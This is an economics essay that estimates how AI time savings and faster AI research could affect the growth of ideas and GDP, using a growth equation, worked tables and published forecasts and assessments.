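A standard equation in growth economics shows what the time savings could be worth if the last two steps hold:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = a \times L^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy. If $A$ is 1% higher, the same workers and machines produce 1% more.
- $L$ is research effort, the effective number of researchers.
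- $a$ is how much a given effort achieves. Better research methods raise it.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) shows how much additional researchers add. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make ideas grow twice as fast. If it is 0.5, ideas grow only 1.41 times as fast, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, then once $A$ has doubled, the same effort produces only an eighth of the earlier growth rate.

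Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling means that $\beta$ is above zero. Google's *Economic Opportunity* cites their estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate. Doubling every 13 years means growing by 5.3% a year. If GDP per person grows by 2% a year, the rise in $L^{\lambda}$ exactly offsets the fall in $A^{-\beta}$ when

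$$\lambda \times 5.3\% = \beta \times 2\%$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta$ is about 2.7. A slightly lower growth rate of 1.8% would give a $\beta$ of 3.

Now suppose that research effort jumps by 18% and then goes on growing at its old rate. Ideas at first grow 18% faster, at 2.36% a year instead of 2%. But this uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the next ones take more effort, and growth slows until it is back at 2%. The stock of ideas stays permanently above its old path by a factor of

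$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\lambda/\beta}$$

A one-time rise in effort therefore lifts the level of $A$ but not its long-run growth rate. The size of the lift depends only on the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is 2 divided by 5.3, or about 0.375. Economists disagree about $\lambda$, but a different value would change $\beta$ in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

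### What seven hours a week would add

Take a scientist who works 45 hours a week. With AI, the same work takes 38.1 hours. If she spends the other 6.9 hours on more research, and AI helps with that too, she gets 45/38.1 = 1.18 times as much done. (If the 6.9 hours already include the savings on the additional work, her week would have taken 51.9 hours without AI and the factor is 51.9/45 = 1.15.)

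If every researcher in the economy did the same, the long-run stock of ideas would be 1.18 to the power of 0.375, or 1.064 times as large. That is 6.4% more, or 5.7% with a $\beta$ of 3. The gain takes a long time to arrive:

| Years after the jump in effort | Growth rate of ideas | Ideas above their old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.20% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2.11% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 2.02% | 6.0% |
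| Long run | 2.00% | 6.4% |

A 6.4% gain would put the economy about three years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That is an excellent return on a tool that costs little compared with a scientist's salary, but it is far short of the transformation discussed in the study's introduction.

### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

The 6.9-hour average excludes respondents who save no time. Including them lowers the average to about 5.2 hours and the long-run gain to 4.7%. If respondents had not already subtracted the time they spend checking AI output, the average could be as low as 3.8 hours and the gain as low as 3.4%. Both figures would fall further if AI enthusiasts were overrepresented in the survey.

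Scientists also don't put all the time they save back into research. Respondents said they use about 70% of it for more output, experiments and harder problems, which would cut the 6.4% to 4.6%. And $L$ includes everyone whose work produces new technology, such as company engineers, whose time savings may be quite different from those of scientists.

The bottleneck could matter more than any of these. The equation treats all research effort the same, but AI mostly saves time on desk work, and 18% more desk work may add very little where experiments limit progress.

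However, AI is improving quickly. If the weekly saving doubled to 13.8 hours, effort would be 1.44 times as large and the long-run gain would be 15%. AI can also improve the ideas themselves, which hours saved don't measure. If AI doubled the share of tested ideas that turn out to be right, $a$ would double and the stock of ideas would end up 30% higher, even if scientists saved no time.

Using a 45-hour week may also understate the gain, because scientists spend much of that week on other duties. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* reports that teaching, reviewing and other non-research work take up 63.4% of researchers' time in the task dataset behind Anthropic's study, which leaves 16.5 hours a week for research. If AI saved a scientist 6.9 hours on the other duties and she used them all for research, her research time would rise by 42% and the long-run gain would be 14%.

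A range of roughly 3% to 15% is reasonable for the kind of savings the survey describes, though no single correction settles the figure. The low end could be lower where experiments are the constraint.

### An invention of a method of invention

The calculation so far treats AI as one improvement that happens once. If AI is an "invention of a method of invention", it keeps making research more effective year after year. In the equation, $a$ then grows steadily. Writing $g_L$ for the growth rate of research effort and $g_a$ for the growth rate of $a$, long-run growth becomes

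$$\text{long-run growth} = \frac{\lambda g_L + g_a}{\beta}$$

Without AI, $g_a$ is zero and growth is the familiar 2%. If AI made research 2% more effective every year, growth would rise to 2.75%. Growth would reach 4% if AI doubled the effectiveness of research every 13 years.

A single doubling lifts the stock of ideas by 30% over many decades, after which growth returns to 2%, while repeated doublings keep growth at 4% for as long as they continue. Google's survey measured time savings only once, so it can't show which case applies. AI would look like an invention of a method of invention only if successive surveys found further gains and those gains showed up in discoveries.

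AI may also be needed just to keep growth at its current rate. If a shortage of researchers in ageing countries slowed the growth of research effort from 5.3% to 2.7% a year, long-run economic growth would fall from 2% to about 1%. AI would then have to double the effectiveness of research about every 26 years to bring growth back to 2%. AI that did this would be enormously valuable, even though growth would not look unusual in the statistics.

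Codreanu and colleagues point out that growth could rise even if AI is not an invention of a method of invention. If computers take over part of the research, research effort can grow with spending on computers as well as with the number of researchers. The other extreme is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design, program or train their own successors.

Recursive self-improvement adds a feedback loop, because AI is itself a product of research. Suppose that $a$ rises with the stock of ideas, in proportion to $A^{\varphi}$. The exponent on $A$ in the growth equation changes from $-\beta$ to $\varphi - \beta$, and there are three possibilities:

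- **$\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$.** Improvements go further than before, but ideas still get harder to find and growth settles down.
- **$\varphi$ equals $\beta$.** The two effects cancel, so even a one-time rise in effort raises growth permanently.
- **$\varphi$ is larger than $\beta$.** Each advance makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. In reality something it leaves out, such as energy or the time experiments take, would intervene first.

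Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is in effect about the size of $\varphi$, and about how much the missing constraints matter.

### Forecasts of a transformation

The heads of AI companies expect far more than a few per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the time needed to design a drug might fall from an average of ten years to months or even weeks.

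Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. It therefore concerns AI that does research itself, and Google's survey of scientists who save seven hours a week is only weak evidence against it. Developments in mathematics lend some support to the forecast, since AI agents now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A tenfold speed-up is harder in medicine, because AI would have to remove 90% of the time between a question and a usable treatment. That time includes the months in which doctors wait to see whether patients get better. Hassabis spoke of designing a drug, which takes up only part of it.

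In *AI in Science* (2026), a paper separate from Google's similarly titled study, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl advise discounting such forecasts somewhat, because company heads may be too optimistic and optimism helps them raise money. MIT FutureTech, a partner in Google's study that supplied its task taxonomy, agrees with the direction of the claims but describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent" about their size in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026).

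### Doubts about the next ten years

The best-known sceptic is Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he estimated that over ten years AI would raise US GDP by at most 0.90% and total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.55%. Both increases average less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

The estimate covers AI that takes over or assists with existing tasks in the economy. Acemoglu left out revolutionary effects on science because they did not seem likely within ten years. People who cite the 0.90% as a forecast of AI's economic effect through science are therefore misreading it.

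AI's advances in mathematics make that omission harder to defend than it was in 2024. But the growth model partly supports Acemoglu on timing. In the worked example, less than half of the gain from the seven hours arrives within ten years, even though the model assumes that companies use new ideas immediately. A drug target discovered in 2026 is unlikely to affect GDP by 2034.

Charles Jones of Stanford, a co-author of the Bloom paper, has moved between the two sides. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's estimate with a thought experiment from 2024 in which Jones considered growth of perhaps 10% a year. Jones's more recent work emphasizes "weak links", meaning tasks that hold everything else back. For example, cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. If computers did all of it instantly and for free, output would rise by only 50%, because

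$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/3} = 1.5$$

This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti also built a model in which automation gradually spreads and feeds back into research. Output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years, and 19% above it after 40. The 20-year figure is close to the 4.3% in the worked example, so economists could not use GDP data to distinguish the two cases for a couple of decades. The paths then separate because the gain from a one-time saving of seven hours has nearly stopped growing by that point, while the gain from continuing automation has barely begun.

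### AI as a better search

Agrawal and colleagues try to accommodate both sides. They see the main difficulty of frontier science as searching through a vast number of combinations. A protein of 100 amino acids, for instance, has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, since each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. Scientists can test only a tiny fraction of them. An AI that predicts which sequences are likely to work can help scientists choose which to test, even if it understands nothing about why they work.

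They divide research into four stages: finding a question, generating ideas, designing a candidate solution and testing it. They assume that the overall productivity of science is the product of the four stages' productivities. Doubling the productivity of any one stage therefore doubles the total, so AI that helps only with design could still transform science. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a faster design stage saves at most the time that design used to take.

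A multiplicative model fits AI that raises the hit rate, while Amdahl's law fits AI that only produces the same candidates faster. Google's survey covered time and the number of untested hypotheses, so its results are mainly relevant to AI that speeds up the production of candidates.

Their growth equation is also more optimistic than Bloom's. It has the form that the economist Paul Romer used in 1990:

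$$\text{growth rate of } A = \omega \times S$$

Here $S$ is the number of scientists and $\omega$ (omega) is their productivity. If $\omega$ stays constant, meaning ideas do not get harder to find, an 18% increase in effort would permanently raise growth from 2% to 2.36%. Bloom presents evidence that $\omega$ has been falling for decades. Agrawal and colleagues would count a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% as transformational, and they are cautious about scenarios of much faster growth because even small increases have been so hard to achieve.

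They expect scientists to remain necessary for about ten years, mainly for judgement in deciding what matters, weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes, especially when data are scarce. In their model, the gains from better AI depend on how many scientists become expert in using it, so training could matter as much as the next AI model. They assume that scientists' judgement will still be needed, but do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. If it does so sooner than they expect, their forecast will be too cautious.

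### Anthropic's scenarios for faster research

Anthropic's report on scientists' use of Claude includes both usage data and an estimate of how much AI could speed up research. One of its three lead authors, the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), has studied how bottlenecks limit AI's effect on research. As AI takes over some of a project's essential tasks, the remaining tasks increasingly limit the project.

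The report considers two levels of AI. The first is current AI with widespread adoption. 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports that it could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. In the second, AI does everything that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results, which assume that research budgets stay the same:

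| Field | Research output with current AI | Research output if AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

The results for current AI are close to what Amdahl's law would give. If AI took over 27% of scientists' hours and required none of their time, they could do 1.37 times as much work. At 52%, they could do 2.08 times as much. The laboratory result is higher than the law would give. Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, and if only that remained, their output would be 2.5 times its current level. Reaching three or four times would require a further gain, such as fewer physical steps for each result.

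With 16.5 hours of research in a 45-hour week, the median of 38% comes to about 6.3 hours. 凤凰网 converts it into nearly two days of a five-day week, which would be true of a scientist who did nothing but research. The 6.3 hours is close to the 6.9 hours in Google's survey, but the survey figure is the time scientists think they already save, not the time AI could take over in principle.

According to Radar Digital, the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, or for the quality of hypotheses. Not fully counting costs makes the results for laboratory science look too high, since three times as many projects need a lot more reagents, which a fixed budget may not cover. Accounting for better hypotheses would raise the results. Anthropic presents the numbers as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, so headlines about "16 times" are misleading.

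Many scientists expect something like the second scenario. In an Anthropic survey of 528 scientists, about 40% said they believe AI will carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% by 2035, while 16% think it never will. Most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already used AI.

The growth equation shows what such speed-ups would mean if they applied to all research in the economy, happened overnight and never improved further:

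| Research output multiplied by | Ideas above their old path after 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (chemistry, current AI) | 6% | 14% |
| 2.02 (statistics, current AI) | 14% | 30% |
| 3.5 (laboratory science, all non-physical work) | 30% | 60% |
| 16 (computing, all non-physical work) | 110% | 183% |

These results show that a one-time gain can be large. In the last row, the stock of ideas more than doubles within a decade, although growth eventually returns to 2%. The results are not a forecast of GDP, since no economy could absorb so many ideas overnight.

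Another Anthropic paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), directly models how AI could affect US GDP by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, according to Fortune (2026), and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. i-SCOOP reports that GDP in this scenario is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and GDP is 32.4% higher, which probably requires AI that improves itself and extraordinarily fast adoption by businesses.

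Most of that growth comes from AI doing knowledge work across the economy. AI could therefore raise growth a great deal by 2030 even if science barely sped up, and a boom alone would not show that AI had made ideas easier to find.

### AI research as a test case

A large acceleration should appear first in AI research. Its experiments run on computers, its researchers know the tools best, and any improvement in AI feeds into the next round of research.

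In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker capability than building them alone.

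AI could contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, steady progress requires ever more research effort, and AI may be supplying part of that effort. In the growth equation, the growth rate stays the same if a rise in $a$ only offsets a rise in difficulty.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also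 says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's figures show a larger gain in activity than in progress. The company reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast. The three figures come from different months and methods, so their exact ratios mean little, but their order is what one would expect if code is only one input to research and staff overestimate their own gains.

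If the same thing happens elsewhere in science, a 15% to 18% gain in what scientists get done would produce a smaller gain in discoveries. Most sciences also involve more physical work than AI research does, so the gap between the two gains should be larger in those fields.

The acceleration at Anthropic could still matter a great deal for science if each gain in research speed leads to further gains. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. In the growth equation, this requires $\varphi$ to exceed $\beta$ within AI research, and one doubling of speed does not establish that. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but the limit may still lie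 ahead, for example in the supply of chips.

If AI rapidly improved itself, the survey's seven-hour figure would very soon be out of date. The effect on the rest of science would then depend on how far a much better AI could reduce the number of experiments needed or run them itself.
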